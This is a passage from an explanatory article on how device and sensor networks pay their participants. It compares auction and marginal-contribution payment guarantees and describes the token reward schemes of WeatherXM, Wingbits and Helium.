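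Even when devices keep adjusting, many learning algorithms lead to a pattern of participation in which no device would have done better by always joining or always staying out. For such patterns, both the Shapley and marginal-contribution formulas guarantee a ratio of 2/(1 − 2λ) on average if λ is below 1/2.

### What the platform gives up

In large additive markets, the guarantees compare as follows.

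| Method | Device's decision | Does the best choice depend on rivals? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful auction | what cost to report | no | 1.58 |
| Paying the asking price | what price to ask | yes | 2 |
| Marginal-contribution payments | whether to take part | yes | 2 |

Truthful bids can therefore raise the guarantee from 50 to about 63 percent of the optimum. Owners also don't need to predict what others will do when bids are truthful. Under the marginal-contribution formula, by contrast, sensor P receives $15 if Q takes part but $40 if Q stays out. If P's cost were $20, its owner would lose $5 or gain $20 depending on Q's decision.

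When contributions overlap, the marginal-contribution formula appears to do better than the best polynomial-time truthful mechanism for large markets, which has a ratio of 2.58. But under the formula the devices must find a stable outcome themselves, and *Compensation Design* proves that this is as hard as a class of search problems for which no fast algorithm is known. Devices that join and leave one at a time may need exponentially many moves to reach one, even in a large market. If valuations are additive and in whole numbers, the number of moves grows at most with the square of the total value.

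In return, the platform runs no auction and owners never disclose their costs. The formula also discourages owners from registering exact duplicates of their sensors, because two sensors that cover the same cells add nothing to each other and both earn nothing. However, two honest owners with the same coverage would also earn nothing until one of them left.

### How existing networks pay

Several device networks use formulas to set payments in digital tokens. WeatherXM, a network of privately owned weather stations, bases rewards on data quality, evidence of location and type of hardware, according to its *How does the Reward Mechanism operate*. Frequent moves lower a station's location score. The first version of the formula mainly checked whether a station was connected, and WeatherXM's *Reward Mechanism* describes how later versions added data quality and location.

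Wingbits pays people who run receivers for aircraft signals. Its *How Rewards Work* describes a bonus for low-altitude data around some 500 airports, each with seven map cells. Every day, the company adds 24 tokens to the bonus pool for each cell where at least one station delivers 100 or more position messages. As in a coverage valuation, a second station in the same cell doesn't enlarge the pool. However, the pool grows with the area covered, while the budget B is fixed.

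Helium's hotspots are small radio stations that forward messages from IoT devices. Under an older scheme described in Helium's *Mining and Token Rewards*, set shares of the rewards went to different kinds of work, including sending and receiving test signals that demonstrate radio coverage. Once a hotspot was running, its owner had nothing more to do, and the hotspot could earn rewards for coverage that no customer used. According to HeliumGeek's *HIP 149 Passed*, a guide for hotspot owners, the network is now moving from rewarding coverage to paying for the data that hotspots carry.
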